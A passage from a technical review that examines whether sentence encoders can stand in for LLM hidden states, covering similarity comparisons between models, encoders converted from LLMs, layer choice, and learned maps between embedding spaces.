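| Own forced-choice answers | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Own free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Chance | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that a straight line fitted to BERT's similarities would account for about 1% of the variation in the LLM's, compared with about 55% for the consensus. BERT does better on near neighbours. For each noun, it shares an average of about 0.8 out of five nearest neighbours with the LLM, which is 160 times the chance level and about the same as FastText. Still, someone who used BERT to find the five nouns closest to "museum" in one of these LLMs would typically get four wrong.

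The consensus has some advantages unrelated to being made of LLMs. It averages over more than 240 layers, which cancels out many of the peculiarities of any one layer, and it uses the same prompts as the target model, while BERT had its own prompt and FastText had none. Switching from the fixed prompts to natural sentences lowered the consensus's correlation from about 0.80 to 0.57, but it also lowered BERT's from 0.12 to 0.08, so the gap between them did not close.

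Models also vary widely around these averages. For forced-choice answers, the mean correlation ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice prompt. Even the consensus shared only 28% of the five nearest neighbours with Qwen2.5-7B when the nouns came from natural sentences. Correlations also vary between layers, so BERT may match some layers considerably better than its average of 0.11. A researcher who can choose the layer would care more about the best layer's correlation, corrected for the search across layers, than about the average.

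### Why the BERT score may be too low

Schiekiera and colleagues centered the LLMs' hidden states, but their appendix mentions no centering for BERT's vectors, although it gives the prompt, layer and similarity measure. If they didn't center BERT's vectors, a few dominant dimensions may have distorted its cosines. Centering did matter for the LLMs. When they repeated their prediction of hidden-state similarities (described below) without it, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.569 to 0.493.

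Distorted cosines might also explain why BERT falls behind FastText on correlation but not on the five nearest neighbours. There are other possible explanations, and the quickest way to test this one would be to center BERT's vectors and rerun the comparison. The final layer may also be a poor choice, since BERT uses it to fill in missing words.

Even a corrected score would be weak evidence about modern encoders, because BERT lacks their contrastive training, which could move an encoder's similarity structure closer to an LLM's or further away. Single nouns are also a strange test for a model built to represent sentences.

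### Predicting similarities for unseen words

The correlations treat each reference separately. To find out whether an LLM's behaviour adds anything to the others, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_{ij}^{\text{FastText}}+\beta_2 s_{ij}^{\text{BERT}}+\beta_3 s_{ij}^{\text{consensus}}+\beta_4 s_{ij}^{\text{choice}}+\beta_5 s_{ij}^{\text{free}}$$

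Here $\hat s_{ij}$ is the predicted cosine between the hidden states of nouns $i$ and $j$ at one layer, and each $s_{ij}$ on the right is their similarity according to one reference. The researchers fitted the weights on pairs drawn from 4,000 nouns and tested them on all 499,500 pairs of the other 1,000. No noun appeared in both groups, so accurate predictions on the test pairs could not come from memorising individual nouns.

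The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test pairs that the prediction explains. FastText, BERT and the consensus together averaged 0.569, and adding the two behavioural measures raised this to 0.587. The paper gives the gain from forced choice alone as 0.022, slightly more than the difference between those two totals. The improvement was much larger in some cases, up to 0.159 for Gemma-2-9B with natural sentences. The highest score with all the predictors was 0.844, for Llama-3.1-8B with the question about meaning.

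The regression results don't separate BERT's contribution from that of the consensus, but BERT's was probably small. A correlation of 0.74 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.55, so the consensus alone could account for nearly all of the regression's $R^2$ of 0.569. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different word pairs.

The eight LLMs' behaviour is easy to tell apart, although a gain of 0.018 may suggest that they hardly differ. An encoder can't capture any of the differences between them. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify an LLM from its forced-choice similarities between one noun and 1,000 others. It was right 99.96% of the time on nouns it had not seen in training, compared with 12.5% by chance. With free associations, it was right 58.7% of the time.

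### Static word vectors

FastText's low score suggests that LLMs have more in common than a record of which words tend to occur together. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static word vectors. They placed about 300 words in six short prompts, such as one about the "sensory and perceptual properties" of the word, and used 23 LLMs with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured agreement with a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and calibrated their comparisons with Gröger and colleagues' shuffling method.

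Most pairs of LLMs scored above 0.7 at matching relative depths, with a modest drop near the final layers. LLMs agreed much less with Word2Vec and GloVe. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen score between two LLMs would be higher than a randomly chosen score between an LLM and either set of static vectors at least 91% of the time. Scrambling the wording of the prompts also reduced agreement between LLMs, especially in deeper layers, so the shared structure depends on context as well as the words.

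The choice of words affects the result too. Word2Vec and GloVe matched the LLMs better on words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec than on more isolated ones. Similarly, Schiekiera and colleagues found that the correlation between forced-choice answers and hidden states rose from 0.37 for the least frequent third of their nouns to 0.47 for the most frequent third. A score from one word list may therefore not hold for another.

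In a second test, Hu and colleagues took 40 words and 100 Wikipedia passages for each, and compared how different LLMs arranged their 100 representations of each word. Most pairs of LLMs again scored above 0.7. Static vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe can't capture these arrangements because a word's vector is identical in all 100 passages. A sentence encoder's vector changes with the passage, so the poor results for Word2Vec and GloVe don't show that an encoder would do equally badly.

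### Trained sentence encoders

Mahajan and colleagues computed cosines between about 80,000 English words in each of several models and used Spearman's correlation to compare the models. They report that Sentence-BERT (SBERT) has a semantic space "very similar to those of LLMs like ADA and PaLM," which at first seems encouraging for encoders.

"ADA" is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and "PaLM" is Google's Gecko-001. Both are embedding models, but the paper groups them with Llama and Mistral because of their size. It found that SBERT resembles these two larger embedding models, which is weak evidence about the hidden states of an LLM that generates text. Among the models whose hidden states the study used, Llama and Mistral were the most similar to each other. The least similar pair in the whole comparison was Llama 3 and SimCSE, a sentence encoder.

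Encoders don't always agree with one another either. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) compared six models in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, a smaller forerunner of this study. They found that SBERT and ada-002 were the most similar pair. The least similar pair was ada-002 and the Universal Sentence Encoder, though both are embedding models. So a good result for one encoder doesn't show that others would do as well.

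These comparisons put the LLMs at a disadvantage because they use the final layer and give the model each word without context. The resulting vectors performed very differently on an analogy test in the later paper. The test subtracts one word's vector from another's, adds the difference to a third word's vector, and checks whether the nearest word completes the analogy. The encoders Ada-002 and SBERT succeeded 41% and 24% of the time, compared with 14% for Llama 2 and about 5% each for Llama 3 and Mistral. SimCSE was an exception among the encoders, at 2.5%.

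Mahajan and colleagues also examined whole sentences, but scored each model separately. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences built around each of 1,200 words, and altered versions of those sentences, then measured the angle between the vectors of the original and altered sentences. The table shows the average angles in degrees for two encoders and two LLMs.

| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 | Mistral |
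|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | 18.1 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Replace a word with an antonym | 27.2 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Add a negation | 38.5 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Change active to passive | 25.1 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Turn it into a question | 33.0 | 21.7 | 30.5 | 26.7 |
| Turn it into an exclamation | 38.6 | 27.0 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
| Paraphrase it | 42.6 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 25.9 |
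| Jumble the words | 19.5 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 27.9 |
| Use the word in another sense | 75.5 | 57.8 | 52.5 | 42.0 |

Angles from different models aren't directly comparable, but each model's angles can be used to rank the nine changes from smallest to largest. Correlating these rankings is a very crude kind of RSA. The correlation is 0.95 between the two encoders and 0.98 between the two LLMs, but only 0.45 to 0.50 between each encoder and each LLM. An exception is OpenELM, a smaller LLM in the same study, whose ranking correlates at about 0.8 with those of both SBERT and Llama 3.

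Much of the disagreement comes from jumbled sentences. SBERT and SimCSE place a jumbled sentence closer to the original than a paraphrase is, while Llama 3 and Mistral do the reverse. Without the jumbled sentences, the correlations between encoders and LLMs rise to between 0.71 and 0.79. The pooling method could be responsible for part of the disagreement. If an LLM's sentence vector comes from the last token, jumbling may change it a lot by putting a different word at the end.

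Nine averages are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they can't show whether two models place the same individual sentences close together. But they suggest that an encoder and an LLM can rank common kinds of rewording quite differently, even when models of the same type rank them almost identically.

### One encoder, many layers

A single score for an LLM also leaves out the differences between its layers. Wolfram and Schein found agreement at matching depths in every pair of their 24 models. To test whether this arose only because neighbouring layers resemble each other, they repeatedly scrambled each table of layer-by-layer scores in five-by-five blocks. The largest p-value for any pair was about 0.005. Agreement was about as strong in the middle layers as in the early and late ones.

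An encoder has only one vector per text, so it can't match a whole sequence of different arrangements. Let $E$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of a text according to the encoder, and $A$ and $B$ its $k$ nearest neighbours at two layers of an LLM. Then

$$\frac{|E\cap A|}{k}+\frac{|E\cap B|}{k}\;\le\;1+\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

because a neighbour in $E$ can count towards both terms on the left only if it belongs to both $A$ and $B$. The same limit applies to averages over many texts. Since layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common for the notice about ice-climbing training, an encoder that shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 10 could share at most three with layer 30.

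Two experiments by Wolfram and Schein hint that a sentence encoder would best match a language model's middle layers, though they included no encoder, so their results don't show which layers one would match. When they used random strings of characters, strings with the same last few characters were neighbours in early and late layers but not in middle layers. When they gave English texts to one model and German translations to another, agreement between the models fell sharply, and what remained was strongest in the middle layers. Middle layers thus seem to depend less on surface wording, which a good encoder should ignore.

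Another experiment shows why a match on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar neighbours in all layers on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that contained instructions. An encoder that matched both models well on web text could not match both equally well where they diverged.

### Whether convergence makes an encoder a good stand-in

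The agreement between LLMs raises the possibility that all good models of language, including encoders, end up with much the same similarity structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They treat images and texts as different projections of one underlying world, and argue that the similarity structures of networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of that world.

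They expect this partly because each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for all of them. They also argue that a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected comparisons of this kind for chance, the trend remained for shared neighbours but weakened or disappeared for overall geometry.

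Hu and colleagues found a related trend among LLMs. They measured how each word's vector shifts when the prompt around it changes, and compared each model's shifts with those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model they tested. Models that agreed more with Qwen2.5-32B tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.78). The correlation between agreement and model size was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could explain both high scores and high agreement.

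Even if the hypothesis is right, a given encoder may not be a good stand-in today. The hypothesis predicts that agreement will grow as models become more capable and more general. A 33-million-parameter encoder is neither, and its contrastive training rewards only one kind of task. Huh and colleagues report a case in which specialisation reduced agreement. CLIP, an image-and-text model, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but agreed less after further training to classify images.

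It is also tempting to reason that if an encoder agrees with one LLM, and that LLM agrees with another, the encoder must agree with the second LLM too. But correlations don't chain together like this. If an encoder $E$ correlates at $r_{EA}$ with model $A$, and $A$ correlates at $r_{AB}$ with model $B$ over the same pairs of texts, the only guarantee is

$$r_{EB}\;\ge\; r_{EA}\,r_{AB}-\sqrt{(1-r_{EA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

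If an encoder correlates at 0.7 with one LLM, and that LLM correlates at 0.7 with a second, the correlation between the encoder and the second LLM could be as low as −0.02. If both correlations are 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. The actual correlation will often be higher than the minimum, but validating an encoder on Llama doesn't validate it for GPT-4o unless both correlations are very high.

If models converged completely, an encoder would be accurate, but the similarity structure would contain nothing specific to any one model. Current models are some way from complete convergence, and the evidence for agreement is much stronger between LLMs than between LLMs and encoders. A better stand-in for a closed model is therefore probably the hidden states of several open LLMs, with similarities averaged across models. This takes more computation than using an encoder, and outsiders can't check the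 result against the closed model's own hidden states. It also extrapolates from studies whose largest LLMs had about 70 billion parameters.

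## What contrastive training changes, even when the encoder starts as a language model

Many of the strongest current encoders began as decoder-only LLMs that developers trained further to produce embeddings. Such an encoder has the same layers as its base model and started from the same weights, so it should be the best candidate to stand in for that model's hidden states.

### From language model to encoder

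The developer removes the output layer that computes next-token probabilities, chooses a pooling method, decides whether to change self-attention, and then trains the resulting model with a contrastive loss.

The right pooling method depends on whether the LLM keeps its causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. Last-token pooling suits an unmodified LLM, while averaging makes more sense if the developer removes the mask. But removing the mask changes the hidden states even before any further training. In the museum sentence, the vector for "museum" then depends on "Sundays", which it doesn't in the base model.

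E5-Mistral-7B and LLM2Vec, both from 2024, turn language models into encoders in different ways. E5-Mistral-7B keeps Mistral-7B's causal mask, uses last-token pooling, and is trained contrastively on varied examples written by proprietary LLMs. LLM2Vec removes the mask, trains the model to fill in hidden words so that it adapts to attending in both directions, and then applies contrastive training. In its unsupervised form, each matching pair is one sentence encoded twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. A supervised form adds training on labelled pairs.

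Removing the causal attention mask doesn't always help. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several LLMs the same contrastive training with and without the mask. Most of the models scored lower on 30 embedding tasks without it; Mistral-7B was the exception. Lin and colleagues suspect that the new attention pattern makes it harder for a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

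Their own method keeps the mask and supplies the missing context through an extra token. E5-base-v2, an encoder with 110 million parameters, turns the text into one vector, and a small trained network converts that vector into an input token for the LLM, placed before the text. The final embedding joins the last-layer hidden states at the extra token and at the end of the text. Training uses InfoNCE on about 1.5 million retrieval examples.

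Half of a Causal2Vec embedding therefore comes from a position before the text, where the model has access only to the task instruction and the small encoder's summary. A researcher who used the embedding as a stand-in for Mistral would partly be studying E5-base-v2.

The Mistral-7B versions of these encoders score 64.6 (E5-Mistral), 64.8 (LLM2Vec) and 66.1 (Causal2Vec) on the 56 English datasets of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). They perform about equally well but compute their vectors in quite different ways, so a benchmark score is a poor measure of how much of the base model's similarity structure the conversion preserved.

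### Similar continuations and similar meanings

The two kinds of training are more alike on paper than one might expect. An LLM computes the probability that token $x$ comes next from the final hidden state $h$ and an output vector $w_x$ for that token:

$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(h\cdot w_x)}{\sum_{y}\exp(h\cdot w_y)}$$

The loss in next-token training is $-\log p(x)$, where $x$ is the token that came next. As *LLM-based Embeddings* points out, this is InfoNCE with dot products instead of cosines. The hidden state takes the place of the first text, the next token's output vector is its match, and the output vectors of all other tokens are the wrong answers. Next-token training differs from contrastive training in that it compares a text with single tokens rather than with other texts.

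This has a strong consequence for the last layer. Suppose two texts lead to exactly the same next-token probabilities, and call their final hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$. For any two tokens $x$ and $y$, the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same after both texts, so

$$(h_1-h_2)\cdot(w_x-w_y)=0$$

Qwen3-8B has about 150,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so the differences between output vectors almost certainly span the whole space. The equation can then hold for all pairs of tokens only if $h_1=h_2$. Two texts that lead to exactly the same next-token probabilities therefore have the same final hidden state at their last position (once the model has rescaled it to a standard size), whatever they are about. Real texts rarely match exactly, so the hidden state can still encode some of the subject matter through small differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

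*LLM-based Embeddings* illustrates the problem with two sentences. In one, a merger has won approval after months of negotiations and the CEO says the deal was "done". In the other, a patient is stable after months of recovery and the surgeon says the procedure was "done". Just before the final word, both sentences are likely to continue with a word like "done", "complete" or "successful", so their hidden states may be close together even though one is about business and the other about medicine. The paper doesn't give a measured similarity for the pair.

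Contrastive training would push the two sentences apart if the merger sentence were matched with a news report about the same companies and the surgeon's sentence appeared in the batch as a wrong answer. Conversely, an encoder trained for retrieval should place "When does the museum close on Sundays?" close to "The museum closes at five on Sundays." Next-token training gives the LLM no direct reason to do so, because the question is likely to be followed by an answer and the statement by another statement, perhaps about Mondays.

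The paper's experiments support the first half of this account, that hidden states specialise in the immediate continuation. Probes predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from hidden states than from averaged value vectors, the vectors that self-attention passes between tokens. Another experiment used the first 50 to 150 tokens of long documents to predict tokens at various distances. The final hidden state scored above 0.7 on the next token, against about 0.5 for value vectors (1 would mean that the correct token always ranked first). For later tokens its score fell sharply, and value vectors scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher. However, the value vectors had an advantage because the model weighted them using attention from the later positions, which is impossible for a sentence vector computed in advance.

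In another test, the researchers cut long documents in two and used embeddings from each layer to match every first part with its second part. Value vectors performed steadily better in deeper layers. Hidden states were competitive only in the earliest layers, and their performance then declined and partly recovered. Early layers may have done well simply because both parts of a document repeat the same names and terms.

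### Why middle layers often make better embeddings

If the last layer specialises in predicting the next token, an earlier layer may describe the text better. *Layer by Layer* tested this on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks from MTEB, using each layer's output as the embedding. The models included BERT, the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without self-attention. In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

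The paper's explanation is that middle layers keep the important information and discard low-level noise. To measure this compression, it takes all the token vectors of one text as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computes

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which show how strongly the vectors extend in each direction. If all the token vectors lie along one line, $S$ is 0. If eight tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, it is $\log 8\approx 2.08$. In Pythia, $S$ dips in the middle layers. It stays high throughout BERT, which has access to the whole text at every position, and changes little with depth in Mamba.

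Four image transformers that don't predict their input piece by piece kept improving up to the last layer. AIM, an image transformer that does, had the same dip in its middle layers and performed best there. *Layer by Layer* concludes that sequential prediction causes this pattern, rather than anything about language.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper reports that middle layers do better than the last layer in every language architecture it tested, including BERT, which has no such dip. A simpler explanation that would cover both cases is that BERT and the LLMs all use their last layer to predict tokens, so that layer has to contain what the prediction needs, whether or not the middle layers compress anything.

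The result suggests that an encoder's vectors are more likely to resemble an LLM's middle layers than its last layer. The German translations in Wolfram and Schein's study gave weak evidence of the same pattern. But even if the encoder's vectors and the middle layers are similarly useful on such tasks, they may not give a text the same near neighbours.

### Sentence vectors from an unconverted model

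Prompting can also get around the problem, without changing the weights. PromptEOL wraps the text in a prompt ending "means in one word:" and uses the hidden state at the last token. That state still reflects the next word, but the likely next word is now a summary of the text, perhaps "business" for the merger and "surgery" for the operation. MetaEOL averages the results of eight prompts written for different tasks, which requires running the model eight times. Echo embeddings repeat the text and average over the second copy, where even the first token can draw on the whole text.

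*LLM-based Embeddings* compared these methods on 14 embedding tasks. The table shows average scores, with two converted encoders in the last row for comparison.

| Source of the vector | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Weighted average over tokens, last layer | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| One-word prompt (PromptEOL) | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| Repeated text (Echo) | 46.5 | not tested |
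| Eight prompts (MetaEOL) | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Averaged value vectors, no prompt | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Converted encoder (LLM2Vec or Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 66.1 | 73.0 |

Prompts recover a good part of what conversion achieves, so the base model already contained much of the information about meaning. But a one-word summary can discard too much, since "taxation" may be a fair summary of a dozen different arguments about tax. On a task that asks for the best counterargument to a given argument, PromptEOL with Llama-2 scored 11.7, while a plain average of hidden states from several later layers scored 47.5.

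A prompt can also reverse the advantage of middle layers. When Mantha used a prompt that labelled the exam texts as question and answer, the trained networks reached 47.1% accuracy on validation questions using the last layer of Granite-4.2-3B, compared with 37.0% using a layer halfway up. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is far larger than Mantha's margin of about 1.5 points. A likely reason is that the prompt makes the next-token prediction informative about the text, and the model completes that prediction in its last layers.

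Hidden states from the model's own output can be even more informative. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described in an image caption and averaged the final-layer hidden states over the 128 tokens it generated. They compared the similarities among 1,024 captions with a vision model's similarities among the matching images. Agreement was 0.410 on a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, compared with 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt's tokens. Since the prompt asked about appearance, the generated text probably added visual details missing from the caption.

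These vectors all come from the LLM's own weights, so they can reveal differences between LLMs. But they capture the model's state while it summarises or imagines something. Studying how Llama represents a question while answering it requires the hidden states from that task, which may be arranged quite differently.

### How far conversion moves the similarities

The most direct test of a converted encoder would compare its similarity structure with that of its base model on the same texts. *Layer by Layer* comes close by comparing Llama-3-8B with two LLM2Vec versions of it. Both versions were less sensitive than the base to small changes in the text, such as swapped characters. The spread of token vectors within a text, measured by $S$, rose in the unsupervised version and fell in the supervised one. So the effect of conversion depends on the training method, even with the same starting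 model. But these measurements describe each model separately, and two models with the same spread can give a text completely different nearest neighbours.

Published benchmark scores put a limit on the agreement. One of the 14 tasks, STSBenchmark, correlates a model's cosines between paired sentences with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. If the base model correlates with the ratings at $r_B$ and the encoder at $r_E$, the correlation between the two models on those pairs satisfies

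$$r_{BE}\;\le\; r_B\,r_E+\sqrt{(1-r_B^2)(1-r_E^2)}$$

Last-token hidden states from Qwen3-8B have a correlation of 0.285 with the ratings, while embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder of the same size and family, have a correlation of 0.936. The correlation between the two models can therefore be at most 0.60. For Llama-2-7B and its LLM2Vec version, the correlations with the ratings are 0.457 and 0.887, so the limit is 0.82. When the language models are prompted with PromptEOL, the limits rise to 0.89 for the Qwen3 pair and 0.97 for the Llama-2 pair.

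These are upper limits on the correlations, which could be much lower. They apply only to the benchmark's sentence pairs and to the last token at the last layer. Centering the base model's hidden states, or using a middle layer, could change them a good deal. But they show that shared architecture and starting weights don't guarantee a close match. Qwen3-Embedding-8B would not reliably rank these sentence pairs by how similarly Qwen3-8B represents them there.

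Conversion seems to most affect the part of the model that the loss acts on directly. In Llama-2-7B, averages of the last layer's hidden states scored 40.5 on the 14 tasks before conversion and 66.1 in LLM2Vec, a gain of about 26 points. Averaged value vectors gained only 12 points. The comparison is rough because the average before conversion weighted some tokens more than others.

Studies of other kinds of training also suggest that later layers change more than early ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare four LLMs before and after training on specific tasks, and found the largest changes in the later layers. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) continued training an encoder on either next-token prediction or filling in hidden words. Both objectives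 changed the middle and deep layers heavily, but only next-token prediction changed the early layers much. If contrastive training follows the same pattern, a converted encoder will differ most from its base model at the last layer, where its embeddings usually come from.

### Different starting models, similar encoders

A converted encoder may also lose what distinguishes its base model from closely related models. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of LLMs, one a further-trained version of the other, before and after converting both into encoders with the same recipe.

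In most pairs, the further training was reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, the method behind many reasoning models. In others, it was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. Converting the models to sentence encoders involved removing the causal mask, averaging the last layer over tokens, and training all the weights with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, on about 1.6 million examples.

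RL made almost no difference to the encoders' quality. Across four pairs of encoders and three benchmarks (multilingual tasks, code, and retrieval that requires reasoning), scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.67 points. Supervised fine-tuning could make a large difference, at least on multilingual tasks, where an encoder made from Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 53.5 and one made from its fine-tuned version scored 41.5. The two were within a point of each other on code and reasoning-based retrieval.

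To see what had happened inside the models, Chan and colleagues compared the hidden states of individual tokens at every layer, without pooling. The texts were step-by-step solutions to difficult maths problems. They used five measures:

- the correlation between each dimension in one model and the same dimension in the other
- whether the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's matches dimensions one to one or mixes them
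- linear CKA
- k-NN overlap
- how well a probe trained on one model's hidden states to recognise news topics worked on the other's

For the rotation, they found the matrix $O$ that minimises $\lVert XO-Y\rVert_F$ while preserving lengths and angles, and computed

$$H_{\mathrm{inv}}=1+\frac{1}{D\log D}\sum_{i,j}O_{ij}^2\log O_{ij}^2$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The score is 1 if each dimension in one model corresponds to exactly one in the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all of them.

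The main supervised pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The main RL pair was the same DeepSeek model and a version NVIDIA had trained further with an unusually long run of RL. The table gives the scores before and after conversion.

| Measure | Supervised pair | RL pair |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match of dimensions | 0.108 → 0.142 | 0.161 → 0.863 |
| Overlap, 5 nearest neighbours | 0.052 → 0.069 | 0.455 → 0.451 |
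| Overlap, 10 nearest neighbours | 0.068 → 0.068 | 0.484 → 0.474 |
| Overlap, 50 nearest neighbours | 0.132 → 0.091 | 0.577 → 0.531 |

This version of k-NN overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either set, so it gives lower values than dividing by $k$ would. An overlap of 0.484 means the models share roughly 6.5 of each token's ten nearest neighbours, and 0.068 means they share about 1.3.

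In the RL pair, linear CKA was high before conversion and rose further. Probes transferred well between the two models before and after conversion. Most of the realignment happened in the first 200 of about 780 training steps. The overlap between the two models' near neighbours, however, fell slightly. Chan and colleagues call the overall effect "manifold realignment" and conclude that RL rearranges local neighbourhoods in a way that contrastive training can't undo.

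The evidence for realignment is weaker than the name suggests. The rise from 0.161 to 0.863 comes from one pair on one set of texts. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the same pair already scored 0.834 before conversion. On the maths texts, the other three RL pairs with scores both before and after conversion moved apart, most clearly the Qwen3-4B pair, which fell from 0.812 to 0.586. The conclusion about local neighbourhoods also needs a control, such as two encoders made from the same base with different random seeds. If those also overlapped by only 0.5, the remaining gap would reflect conversion rather than RL.

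The study also did not compare any base model with its own encoder. Two encoders can be very similar because each stayed close to its base and the bases were already alike, or because the same training data moved both towards a new arrangement that neither base had. The high CKA before conversion fits the first explanation, and the rise afterwards suggests some of the second.

Either way, the results suggest that an encoder may reveal little about a particular LLM. RL can considerably change how a model solves problems, yet encoders made from models before and after RL had nearly the same benchmark scores and a similar overall geometry. A researcher who compared such encoders to study the effects of RL might conclude that it had changed very little.

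For open models, there is also little reason to risk using a converted encoder as a stand-in. It usually has about as many parameters as its base model, so running the base model and reading its hidden states takes about as much compute. If a closed LLM's provider sells an embedding model built from it, as Google does with Gemini Embedding, that encoder may be the closest model to the LLM that outsiders can use, but they can't measure how much the embedding training changed its representations. The best available estimate would come from comparing open models such as Llama-2 with their converted versions, layer by layer on the texts of interest, and assuming that the closed pair differs at least as much.

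## Translating between the two spaces with a learned map

An encoder and an LLM can disagree about which texts are similar even when a simple function converts the encoder's vectors into the LLM's. A researcher with that function could convert the encoder's vectors first and then measure similarity. Most published evidence comes from maps between two encoders or between two LLMs, so it is only indirect evidence about maps from an encoder to an LLM.

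### Fitting a map on paired texts

To fit a map, a researcher runs the same texts through both models. Let $x_i$ be the encoder's vector for text $i$ and $y_i$ the LLM's hidden state at a chosen layer, both centered. Ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert x_iW-y_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

and the solution is

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the vectors. Cross-validation can set the penalty $\lambda$, as it does for probes. Between a small encoder with 384 numbers per text and Qwen3-8B with 4,096, the map has about 1.6 million weights. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest.

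An orthogonal map can only rotate and reflect vectors. The best-fitting one minimises $\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F$ subject to $R^\top R=I$. This is the Procrustes problem, and its solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. The two kinds of vector must have the same number of entries, so researchers often reduce both to a common number first. An orthogonal map preserves all angles and distances, so if one fits closely, the two sets of centred vectors must have similar pairwise similarities. A close fit from a ridge map does not imply this.

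The fit on the training texts says very little. With $p$ numbers per input and $n$ texts, least squares without a penalty explains on average $p/(n-1)$ of the variation in pure noise. That is 38% for 384 numbers and 1,000 texts. In the other direction, from 4,096-dimensional hidden states to an encoder's vectors, it is 82% even with 5,000 texts. The score has to come from held-out texts, for instance as

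$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the translated vector and $\bar y$ the average of the real ones. A map that always returned the average would score 0. A few hidden-state dimensions with very large variation can dominate this score, so it's worth computing it on standardised dimensions as well.

Retrieval is the other common test. The researcher translates a held-out text's vector and checks whether the nearest real vector, among thousands of candidates, belongs to the same text. Top-1 accuracy is the share of texts whose nearest vector is the correct one.

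Maps can also work much better in one direction than in the other. Suppose a hidden state contains both the topic and the wording of a text, while the encoder keeps only the topic. A map from hidden states to encoder vectors could then be perfect, while the reverse map would recover only the topic. And if the encoder outputs 384 numbers, a linear map from them can only produce hidden states that vary along at most 384 directions. Replacing the LLM with the encoder requires the harder direction, from encoder to hidden state.

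### Translation without paired texts

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that a map between two encoders can sometimes be learned without paired examples. They motivate their method, vec2vec, with a security problem in which someone has obtained a database of vectors from an unknown encoder and wants to translate them into the space of a known one, where tools exist for recovering text.

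The training data are two sets of vectors, one from each encoder, for different passages. Each set covers a million passages of 64 tokens from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. An adapter network for each encoder, $A_1$ or $A_2$, converts its vectors into a common latent space. A shared network $T$ processes them there, and an output adapter, $B_1$ or $B_2$, converts them into either encoder's format. Translation from the first encoder to the second is

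$$F_1(x)=B_2(T(A_1(x)))$$

and $F_2$ is the same in reverse. Four losses train the networks together:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and one encoder's latent vectors from the other's. The translator learns to defeat them.
- The reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector that passes through the latent space and back to its own encoder's format.
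- The cycle-consistency loss, $\lVert F_2(F_1(x))-x\rVert^2$, does the same for a vector translated to the other encoder and back.
- The vector-space-preservation loss keeps the pairwise dot products of vectors similar before and after translation.

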